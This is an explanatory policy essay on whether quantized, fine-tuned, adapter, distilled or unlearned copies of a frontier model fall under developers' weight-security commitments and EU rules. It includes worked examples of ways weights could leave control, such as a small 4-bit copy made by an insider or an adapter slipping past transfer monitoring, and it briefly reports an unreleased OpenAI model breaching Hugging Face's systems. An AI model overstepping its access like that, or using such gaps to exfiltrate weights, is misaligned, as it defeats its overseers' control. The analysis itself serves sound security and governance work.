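# When a distilled, quantized or fine-tuned derivative counts as the same protected frontier model

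## What counts as a derivative, and how is one made?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Its developer sets these numbers by training. The program predicts the next word of a text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely, and the process repeats across trillions of words. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, so many companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, keep the weights secret and have said publicly that they guard them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found weight security in 11 of 12 developers' policies.

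Engineers compress a frontier model so that it runs on fewer chips, train variants of it for particular jobs, and use its answers to teach smaller models. From here on, the *original* is the frontier model whose weights a developer says it protects, and a *derivative* is any model or file that someone makes from the original's weights or trains on its outputs. When a developer promises to protect "the model", the question is which derivatives the promise covers.

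Companies with secret weights do not publish lists of their files, but open releases give an idea of how many there can be. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence lists what it released with a family of six models: 380 checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights from different points in training, 23 compressed builds, and a few add-on files. The largest model alone accounts for 68 of the checkpoints. (A checkpoint from before the end of training is a forerunner of the finished model, so the definition above leaves it out, even though one from the last days may be nearly as capable.)

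### Weights and weight controls

Training a frontier model takes extensive computing, large datasets and many unpublished techniques, and the weights are the product of all three. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years of computing for OpenAI's GPT-4 (a GPU is the kind of chip that does this work), and reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the finished weights avoids that expense. By RAND's account, the thief still needs computing to run the model, which it put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), and the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The developer's monitoring and usage limits are on its own servers and are not copied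 with the weights.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of a company's secrets, because they are files that the company can keep on a few secured machines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

Weight controls are measures that limit who can read, copy or move those files. RAND sorts them into five security levels by the attacker they should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions at level 5. At level 2, the weights stay encrypted on servers, and the company tracks copies across its network. At level 3, staff can access the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy, and sensitive steps can require approval from more than one person. Level 4 adds hardware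 that limits how fast data can leave storage, and confidential computing, which shields data from the rest of the machine even while a chip is processing it.

Much of the security of frontier weights depends on their size. RAND assumes that they fill terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block. Security also depends on the company knowing where its copies are, since one of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND lists is to target an additional copy that the company secures less well. Derivatives affect both conditions, because some are much smaller than the original and many are additional copies.

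### Quantization

Developers usually store each weight of a finished model in 16 bits. Quantization stores it in fewer bits, often 8 or 4, by moving each value to the nearest mark on a coarse ruler. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, give the standard recipe. Choose a scale s, which is the distance between two marks. For each weight w, store only the whole number

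q = round(w/s)

and, when the model runs, use s·q in place of w. Take w = 0.237 and s = 0.05. Then w/s is 4.74, which rounds to q = 5, and the restored weight is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The error is 0.013. It can never exceed half a step, here 0.025, as long as the weight lies within the ruler's range. Every weight between 0.225 and 0.275 comes back as 0.25, so no arithmetic on the compressed file alone can tell which of those values the original had.

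With N bits, the scale s is commonly set to the largest absolute weight divided by 2^(N−1) − 1. At 4 bits the divisor is 7, so a set of weights whose largest absolute weight is 0.35 gets s = 0.05. One unusually large weight would make the steps too coarse for all the others, so practical formats give each small group of weights its own scale. The simplest 4-bit format that Kurt (2026) describes in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* has one scale for every 32 weights. Each extra bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance of the error to about a quarter.

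At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes about 2 terabytes (TB). At 4 bits, it takes 0.5 TB. Over a link that carries 100 megabytes a second, sending the first file takes about five and a half hours and the second under an hour and a half. The two-byte rule fits real files well. For example, the largest model in *K2-Horizon* has 379 billion parameters, and its final weights fill 758 gigabytes (GB).

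The 4-bit figure slightly overstates the savings, because the scales also take up space. A group of 32 weights with one 16-bit scale needs 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, so the file shrinks by 72% instead of the ideal 75%. Kurt measured reductions of 68% to 71% for four 4-bit formats of an 8-billion-parameter model. Memory use also shrinks less than the ideal. *FAIR-Calib* (2026), a paper on a quantization method for a different type of language model, reports a 3.1- to 3.2-fold reduction at 4 bits, compared with 4-fold under the basic formula.

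Many copies labelled 4-bit are also mixtures of precisions. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used public 4-bit copies of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion) so that the models would fit into the available GPU memory. The Kimi copy uses 4-bit numbers only for its "routed experts", blocks that the model uses a few at a time, and keeps several other parts at 16 bits. The experts hold most of the weights, so the copy still takes up about 75% less disk space than the original, according to its model card, *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16*.

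Making a quantized copy requires only read access to the weights and one pass over them, with no further training. Kurt converted the 8-billion-parameter model with a single command per format on a server with ordinary processors. The 4-bit versions' average scores on general benchmarks stayed within 1.5 points of the 16-bit version's.

A 4-bit file can also be the finished product rather than a copy of a more precise model. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and 4-bit weights, for which the company used quantization-aware training. In the later stages of training, the model already worked with coarse weights, and the remaining numbers adapted to the rounding. It would be odd to call such a file a derivative of a 16-bit original that nobody was meant to use.

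### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes two choices that fine-tuning requires. The first is the training signal, which may be example answers to copy (supervised fine-tuning) or a reward for good answers (reinforcement learning). The second is which of the model's weights to change.

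Full fine-tuning may change all of a model's weights. Each weight matrix W, a rectangular table of weights, becomes W + ΔW, where ΔW holds the accumulated corrections and has as many entries as W. The result is a complete model of the same size as the original, so a company that wants many variants has to store a full-size copy for each. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, where every fully fine-tuned variant is another 350 GB file.

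Their remedy was to restrict ΔW to a product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. W stays frozen during training, and only B and A change. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B. For example, an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67,108,864 entries. The rank is the inner dimension that B and A share. At rank 16, B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, so together they hold 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% of the full matrix.

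The file containing all the B and A matrices is called an adapter. For GPT-3, at rank 4 and with only two kinds of matrix adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the size of a saved variant roughly 10,000 times, from 350 GB to 35 MB. The base model and a hundred adapters take about 354 GB, while a hundred full copies would take 35 TB. An adapter of this size crosses the 100 MB-per-second link in about a third of a second, so a control meant to detect large transfers would be unlikely to flag it.

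An adapter cannot run alone, because BA is a correction to what W computes. A user can, however, merge the two permanently by computing W + BA once and storing the result. This produces a complete model, and nothing in its format reveals that an adapter was used. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA gives W back. Someone with the merged model and the adapter therefore has the original too, up to rounding. An adapter may add a new skill or change a model's temperament, while those in *K2-Horizon* only speed up text generation, by up to 2.2 times, without loss of quality.

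### Pruning, merging, distillation and unlearning

Pruning removes weights that seem to matter little. The simplest method sets the smallest weights to zero, which makes the file smaller only if its format skips the zeros. Structured pruning deletes whole rows, layers or other components, so the matrices themselves get smaller. The remaining weights keep their old values at first, but developers usually then train the pruned model a little more to repair the damage, which changes those weights too.

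Merging combines the weights of several models with the same architecture, number by number. One way is to average them. Another, task arithmetic, adds each variant's changes to the weights of a common ancestor. If a weight is 0.20 in the ancestor, 0.24 in one variant and 0.17 in another, the merged value is 0.20 + 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.21. *K2-Horizon* describes how the K2 Team used merging for its largest model. The team trained five specialists from one checkpoint, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged them in a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains. A merged model can therefore have several parents, and a promise about one parent may or may not cover it.

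Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Write T(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and S(v) for the student's. The basic distillation loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

L = −Σ T(v) · log S(v)

with the sum running over all tokens v, averaged over the positions in the training text. It is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives three candidate words 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms the loss is about 0.89, while a perfect imitation would score 0.80, and training works on that gap. Someone outside the company often sees only the text that the teacher wrote, without the probabilities. They can then set T to 1 for the word the teacher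 chose and to 0 for the rest, and the formula reduces to −log S(chosen word), which is ordinary training on the teacher's text.

Distillation itself copies no weights from teacher to student, and the two can differ in size and architecture. The student can start from random weights, somebody else's public model, or a pruned copy of the teacher. In the last case, it does descend from the teacher's weights. RAND lists distillation among the ways an attacker could steal a model. Developers also use distillation routinely. For example, the smallest model in *K2-Horizon* was refined in its final stage using several teachers at once.

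Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge from a model. A simple version trains the model to make worse predictions on one collection of text, such as laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses, while keeping its predictions good on a second collection that covers everything the developer wants to preserve. Pacchiardi and colleagues remark that removing knowledge from a model is much easier than adding new knowledge.

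### Five derivatives

Five derivatives of a hypothetical original model, labelled A to E, will serve as recurring test cases. The original has one trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so it takes up 2 TB. It can give real help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks but has been trained to refuse such requests.

| Derivative | How someone makes it | Approximate size | Runs alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
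| A: 4-bit copy | Quantizes the original, with no further training | 0.5 TB | Yes |
| B: non-refusing variant | Fine-tunes all weights on examples of compliance with dangerous requests, for use in testing | 2 TB | Yes |
| C: adapter alone | Trains a rank-16 adapter on the original and stores it elsewhere, without the original | 8 GB | No |
| D: student | Trains a model of 30 billion parameters on text that the original wrote, using none of its weights | 60 GB | Yes |
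| E: unlearned copy | Fine-tunes the original to forget hazardous knowledge | 2 TB | Yes |

The size given for C assumes that the 0.4% ratio from the worked example holds across the whole model. Even a responsible company has reason to make and test a version like B, because testing a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it could do without its refusals. METR cites one such result from OpenAI, which judged that versions of its deep research model from before safety measures were added were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

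### Same model, or same protection?

Whether a derivative is the same model as the original (identity) is a separate question from whether it deserves the same protection (coverage). It is easy to treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second, as in "that's a different model, so the policy doesn't apply to it."

Pacchiardi and colleagues asked when an altered model counts as a new one, because the European Union's AI Act places duties on a model's provider. They concluded that there is no objective threshold and left it to policymakers to set one. They compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. The method of comparison is also a choice. One can compare two models by their general abilities or by their answers to individual questions, and the two methods can disagree. Derivative B, for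 example, may have almost exactly the same general abilities as the original but give opposite answers to dangerous requests.

Coverage depends on what someone could do with a file after stealing it, and whether it is the same model as the original does not determine that. If a developer publishes its weights, the copy on its own server is still the same model, bit for bit, but RAND notes that there is no longer any value in securing particular copies. The adapter C is not a model at all, so it cannot be the same model as the original, but that does not determine how carefully the developer should store it.

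Three tests could decide whether a derivative is covered. Under the shared-parameter test, it is covered if its weights descend from the original's. Under the capability-equivalence test, it is covered if it does about as well as the original on hazard evaluations, which test whether a model can help cause severe harm, such as through biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Under the recovery-cost test, it is covered if its holder can cheaply regain the original's capabilities from it.

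## What do developers' safety frameworks say about derivatives?

In a safety framework, a developer publishes which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI must then apply security controls to the model and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. The "Critical" threshold covers new kinds of danger, such as a model that helps an expert develop a novel pathogen, and requires safeguards even during development.

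Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, used a similar scheme. Every model had to meet a baseline called ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2). A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training build biological or similar weapons had to meet the stricter ASL-3. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July 2026, uses the ASL names only for protections that already exist. It describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make at each threshold.

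Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's current policy defines when two sets of weights are the same model. Both documents base the companies' duties on what a model can do, so the companies had little need for such a definition. They cover derivatives indirectly, through rules about when a changed model needs a new assessment, which weights the security controls protect, and which models the company must report on.

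### When does a changed model need a new assessment?

OpenAI applies its framework to any "new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report lists the ways a model could cause severe harm and the protections against each. The framework gives four examples of deployments it covers: frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance what AI can do, significant changes in how people can use an existing model, and "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Letting customers fine-tune a model and releasing its weights both count as significant changes in use.

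A footnote to the last example, number 6, covers derivatives more generally. Models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model "previously determined not to cross a High capability threshold" ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

The reasoning is sound when the original model is below the High threshold. If a derivative has no more dangerous capability than its original, it must also be below the threshold, and no test is needed. But if the original is above the threshold, the derivative could be on either side. For example, if the threshold is a score of 60 on some hazard evaluation and the original scores 80, a 4-bit copy might score 79 and stay above the threshold, while a small student model might score 45 and fall below it.

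So we cannot assume the converse of the footnote, and OpenAI gives no rule for derivatives of a model above the threshold. Its text allows at least three policies. OpenAI could presume that such a derivative is above the threshold until tests show otherwise, which would fit its promise to start work on safeguards once a system appears likely to cross the threshold. It could test every derivative afresh, as it does with every model the framework covers. Or it could treat the original model's Safeguards Report as covering the derivative too, since the framework exempts deployments whose risks an existing report addresses.

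Relying on the original's report would be reasonable for derivative A, the 4-bit copy, if OpenAI ran the copy behind the same filters and monitoring as the original. It would not be reasonable for derivative B, which does not refuse dangerous requests, because the report may rest partly on evidence that the original refuses them.

When OpenAI published the footnote in April 2025, its omission hardly mattered. The same document said that even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, so nearly every derivative it could make was exempt. By August 2026, OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High threshold for cybersecurity, as it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra. On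 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra is its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The footnote now leaves open the status of every compressed or fine-tuned copy of those two models.

The footnote is also unclear on a smaller point, whether a derivative loses the exemption altogether once its original crosses the High threshold in any area, or only in the area concerned. OpenAI rates its models separately in each area, so a model can be above the threshold for cyberattacks and below it for speeding up AI research, but the footnote refers to "a" High threshold. OpenAI assigns unclear cases of coverage to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders.

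Anthropic's version 2.2 had a more exact rule with a similar gap. The company compared each new or existing model with the last one it had fully assessed. The model counted as "notably more capable" if it met either of two conditions. The first was a fourfold increase in Effective Compute, meaning that the model did as well on the relevant tasks as the earlier one would have if trained with four times as much computation. The second was that six months had passed, allowing improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of bringing out a model's abilities to accumulate. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it.

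If Anthropic had made a 4-bit copy a week after assessing the original, the copy would not have needed a new assessment. It would have been slightly weaker than the original, so it would not have met the fourfold condition, and the six months would not have passed. A non-refusing variant made the same week would not have needed a new assessment either, because its abilities would have been about the same and Anthropic already tested models without the training that makes them refuse.

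The rule covered only increases in ability, so it did not settle whether a weaker derivative of an ASL-3 model could move down to ASL-2. Another passage allowed Anthropic to "deploy or store" a model only if the model was sufficiently far below the thresholds or ASL-3 safeguards were in place. The natural reading is that a derivative of an ASL-3 model, whether stored or in use, stayed at ASL-3 until someone showed that it was weak enough for less. This default is better than leaving the question open.

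Version 2.2 defined comparable capability numerically, though for a narrow purpose. If a model required ASL-3 security that was not yet ready, Anthropic would not train other models with "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as 1x or more in Effective Compute. A model at 0.95x would have been outside the rule while posing almost the same danger. Any capability rule needs a cut-off, but compressed copies tend to fall just below one set at the original's level.

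Anthropic also considered possible derivatives when it judged how close an original model was to a threshold. It included some headroom in case a customer modified the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, or a thief used stolen weights to create a model that reached the threshold. An original that was safe as it stood could therefore need stronger protection because of what others might make from it. This resembles the recovery-cost test. Anthropic admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

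### OpenAI's additions in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document takes its scope from the two laws' definitions of a frontier model and of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its risk assessments apply to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

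For models covered by the EU's rules, OpenAI will update its published risk report if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. Its first example is a material change in capabilities through further post-training, the stage of training that includes fine-tuning. It will not consider an update necessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice. Unlike footnote 6, these conditions apply whether the original model was above or below a threshold. They cover only the report and do not specify how OpenAI must store a changed copy.

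OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were reaching the critical thresholds it described, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The news came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the aim as bringing the company's safeguards together across training and deployment. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra.

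Meanwhile OpenAI introduced interim rules, and it worded them in different ways:

- It requires its new monitoring for training by reinforcement learning, and for evaluations, whenever these involve tools and "models of Sol capability or higher".
- It monitors all use of Astra with tools.
- It requires its strictest security for work "involving Astra or cyber models", and for all other cyber-related work.
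- It promised stronger weight protections and encryption for "higher-capability models".

The phrase "Sol capability or higher" sets a capability threshold, with Sol as the benchmark. A student model trained on Sol's outputs would need the monitoring if it became as capable as Sol, and so would an unrelated model. A 4-bit copy of Sol that scored a point lower would fall short on a strict reading, though engineers at OpenAI would probably treat it as Sol.

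A rule that refers to Astra by name has the opposite weakness. It surely covers a 4-bit Astra, which people would still call Astra, but a smaller model distilled from Astra would probably get its own name. In that case, only the words "cyber models" or a capability rule would cover it.

OpenAI's later overview, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), arranges protections by stage of a model's life. The company contains models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research, monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse once they are public. Derivatives do not fit neatly into this sequence, because engineers can fine-tune a model that is already public and have a new research model the same day.

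### Which weights do the security controls protect?

An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists security practices required for "High capability models", including layered defences, encryption, continuous monitoring, outside audits and access limited to staff who need it. Because the phrase refers to capability, some of the five derivatives are easy to classify. Derivative A, the 4-bit copy, keeps nearly all of the original's abilities, so it is also a High capability model. Derivative D, the student, is one only if it reaches the capability threshold itself. Derivative C, the adapter, has no capability level of its own.

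Derivative B deserves more attention than OpenAI gives it, because OpenAI's own testing method calls for something like it. To find out what an attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, and notes that this "may require a separate model variant". Such a variant is as capable as the original and much more convenient for a thief. Read literally, the framework requires the same controls for it as for the original, but doesn't single it out for additional ones.

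Derivative E, the unlearned copy, is the hardest to place. OpenAI lists unlearning among the safeguards that could support a claim that users cannot get dangerous help from a model. In its change log, it also calls an earlier practice of judging safeguards by rerunning capability evaluations on the safeguarded model "flawed", and promises to examine how well each safeguard holds up. If OpenAI applied the same standard to storage, someone would have to check how easily the knowledge comes back before an unlearned copy could move to a less secure server, even if the copy scored low on biology questions.

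OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is worded differently. Its security measures include protecting "unreleased model weights" through encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by more than one person and detailed logs. "Unreleased" probably means that OpenAI has not published the weights. If it described the model instead, the item would exclude the weights behind any public product, which can hardly be the intention. Read this way, the phrase is broader than "High capability models", because the weights of a weak student are unreleased too. A companion item limits access to "unreleased model parameters", which could include even an adapter. Still, the measures are for the company's frontier models, so a derivative has to count as one to be covered.

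Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined ASL-3 security mainly by the attackers it should stop. The company aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This included attempts by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, but not by state programmes that target Anthropic specifically or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

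Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. They are the people best placed to make a derivative, because quantizing a model or training an adapter on it requires reading its weights. ASL-3 therefore did not have to stop an employee from making a 4-bit copy, a quarter the size of the original, and stealing it. Anthropic recorded its reasons in its change log. It was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to build weapons, and it thought a widely shared jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards) was more likely to lead to that than theft. It added that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much.

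Under version 2.2, Anthropic would also "delete model weights" as a last resort if it could not secure a model well enough even with temporary measures. The passage has no instructions for copies. Deleting a 2 TB original achieves very little if the 0.5 TB version stays on another server, so a serious promise to delete would have to cover at least the quantized and fine-tuned copies. The adapters would matter less, since they cannot run without the original. Anthropic's earlier, non-binding plans for ASL-3, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), refer to "model weights" just as broadly. The plans include temporary access with a colleague's approval, research tools that give no direct access to weights, and files of fake weights as bait for intruders.

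The original 2023 version of Anthropic's policy included a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation by outsiders, who could train student models on the protected models' outputs. Anthropic dropped the commitment in October 2024, reasoning that models stored under ASL-2 had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. OpenAI makes the same inference in footnote 6. Anthropic added that distillation remained a concern for more capable models. But the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2, which applied to those models, addresses theft of weights, and its criteria include no measure against distillation.

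By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was passing certain cyber, biology, chemistry and model-distillation requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This limits what an outsider can collect from Fable 5 to train another model, but it does not determine how anyone should guard a student model that already exists.

### Stolen or modified weights in Anthropic's current policy

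The most direct reference to altered copies in either company's documents is the phrase "stolen or modified model weights" in Anthropic's version 3.4. Anthropic sets out its thresholds in a table with separate columns for its own plans and for its recommendations to the whole industry. The phrase appears only in the recommendations column, in the rows for novel chemical or biological weapons and for automated research.

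Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, through either their products or stolen weights. To support that argument, developers should make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could cause catastrophic harm by accessing or modifying models without authorisation. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly equal to RAND's level 4.

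This recommendation is a good standard for derivatives because it concerns what an attacker could do with a file, so nobody has to decide whether two files are the same model. If a thief could retrain an unlearned copy in a week, the developer could not use the copy's low scores to justify storing it carelessly, because modification is part of the threat. The recommendation also covers a distilled student model whose own weights would be dangerous if an attacker obtained them, whatever the student learned from.

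Anthropic's own commitments are narrower than its industry recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. For help with known weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects, but does not guarantee, that it will keep meeting the recommended standard. For novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider set of uses. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects and much closer logging of its internal work. Anthropic does not mention modified copies in any of these plans. Its recommended standard would cover most of the derivatives that matter, but it has not promised to meet that standard on its own at the thresholds where the recommendations name derivatives.

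### Which models must Anthropic report on?

Under version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models that are publicly available on a chosen date, no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must document each model's test results and safeguards, including security. These requirements apply however Anthropic produced the model, so a small distilled model on sale to the public is covered on the same terms as the flagship.

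Internal models are in scope only if Anthropic determines that they could pose risks from automated research or high-stakes misalignment, and that these risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. High-stakes misalignment means that an AI system with access to sensitive assets might carry out sabotage. At a minimum, any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is in scope.

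Most internal derivatives fail at least one of the conditions. A 4-bit copy that engineers use for quick experiments does not significantly exceed the original. A variant with its refusals removed for biology testing poses mainly a weapons risk, which does not bring an internal model into scope. An old fine-tuned copy sitting unused on a server is not deployed. Anthropic may voluntarily include extra models, and it may guard all of these copies well. But it does not have to give any of them a separate entry in a Risk Report, even though a thief would value some of them as much as the public model.

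Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together "to avoid redundancy", with a justification for each grouping. This is sensible, because a report that covered dozens of near-identical builds one at a time would be very hard to read. However, the policy does not define similarity, and the choice of definition affects the result. If Anthropic grouped the original with its non-refusing variant because their abilities match, evidence about the original's refusals would not apply to the variant. A single security analysis could reasonably cover both, since a thief would get the same abilities from either file.

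### Different treatment within one product range

Models with the same version number can get different levels of protection. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the autumn of 2025, while version 2.2 of its safety framework was in force. It released Sonnet, the larger model, under ASL-3 and Haiku, the smaller and cheaper model, under ASL-2. In Haiku's launch announcement, Anthropic explained that its tests had found only limited risk of the model helping to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

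Anthropic has not disclosed whether Haiku 4.5 was derived from Sonnet 4.5 or trained on its outputs, so the pair can't be cited as a case of a derivative with lighter protection than its original. It is evidence that Anthropic assigned safety levels to each model separately, based on test results. If Haiku had been distilled from Sonnet, the same procedure would have let it receive a lower safety level without any check on how much it would help someone trying to rebuild Sonnet.

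Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and stated on its launch page that Mythos 5 is "the same underlying model as Fable 5", with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable 5 is for general use. When a request touches on certain dangerous topics, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 is for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Anthropic deploys it in collaboration with the US government. The statement about the shared model applies to version 5 of each, and later versions could be built differently.

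OpenAI made a similar division with Astra. It limited access to the most powerful cyber tools while preparing a version for the general public (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The two versions could have the same weights and differ only in permissions, so there may be only one model to protect.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are separate products with separate access rules, but the distinction largely disappears for weight security. The switch to Opus 4.8 is part of the service around the model, so a thief who copied the weights behind Fable 5 would get the model without that switch. A promise to protect Mythos 5 would therefore mean little unless it also covered the weights of Fable 5.

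## Where do laws and licences separate a modified model from a new one?

Legislators and regulators have had to decide when an altered model becomes a new one, mostly to determine which company is responsible for it. Few of them were thinking about stolen weights, but their definitions still matter for weight controls because a legal duty to secure "the model" covers only what the law counts as that model. Developers also borrow these definitions, as OpenAI does for the scope of its Frontier Governance Framework.

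### The European Union's lifecycle rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops the model and offers it in Europe. The heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning models that match the most advanced ones in capability. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The provider of such a model must assess and reduce its risks and protect it against cyberattacks throughout its lifecycle.

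The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address how long that lifecycle lasts. The Commission acknowledges that distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to draw a line around a single model, so it reads "model" broadly. The lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which uses a large amount of data to build general abilities. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, or pays someone else to do, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model.

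This rule gives weight controls a broad scope. If the provider makes a 4-bit copy, a non-refusing variant and an unlearned copy of one original, all three count as the same model, and the duty to protect it covers them all, whatever their scores on hazard evaluations. The provider would also struggle to argue that the unlearned copy has become harmless, because the Commission does not accept safety mitigations as a reason to drop a model from the systemic-risk class, and unlearning looks like a mitigation.

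The consequences the Commission spells out are mostly administrative. Providers keep one set of documents up to date for each model and assess its risks continuously, instead of starting again with every build. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

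### What if another company alters the model?

A different rule applies to a "downstream modifier", a company that modifies somebody else's model. Under the Commission's general test, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change, according to the Commission, is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original.

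Suppose that the trillion-parameter original from the running example uses all its parameters for every token, that its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, and that the developer licenses a copy to another company. The guidelines give a common approximation for training compute,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The original took 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the line is at 4 × 10^25. If the licensee fine-tunes all the weights, P is the same on both sides and cancels out. The one-third rule then comes down to a third of the original's training tokens, here about 6.7 trillion.

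If the licensee trains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, using 10 billion tokens of example answers, the training takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, one two-thousandth of the original's compute. Quantizing the model takes no training, so both changes fall far below the threshold for a new model.

A modifier that cannot determine or estimate the original's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the example, the fixed threshold is a twelfth of the true one. Somewhat oddly, the licensee would therefore become a provider much sooner if the developer kept its training compute secret.

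In its online explanation, the European Commission presents the high threshold as a way to let most companies build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. A modifier that crosses it usually has to document only its own changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the risk and security duties and must notify the Commission.

Compute is a reasonable proxy for how much needs documenting but a poor one for danger, as the non-refusing variant shows. A regulator could try to catch that variant under the general test, because the one-third figure is only indicative and removing refusals arguably changes systemic risk a great deal. Unless the regulator succeeds, the licensee has no duty as a provider to secure its full-size copy of a dangerous model. The European Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects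 of changes above the one-third threshold, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. But foreseeing those effects does not make the licensee's servers secure.

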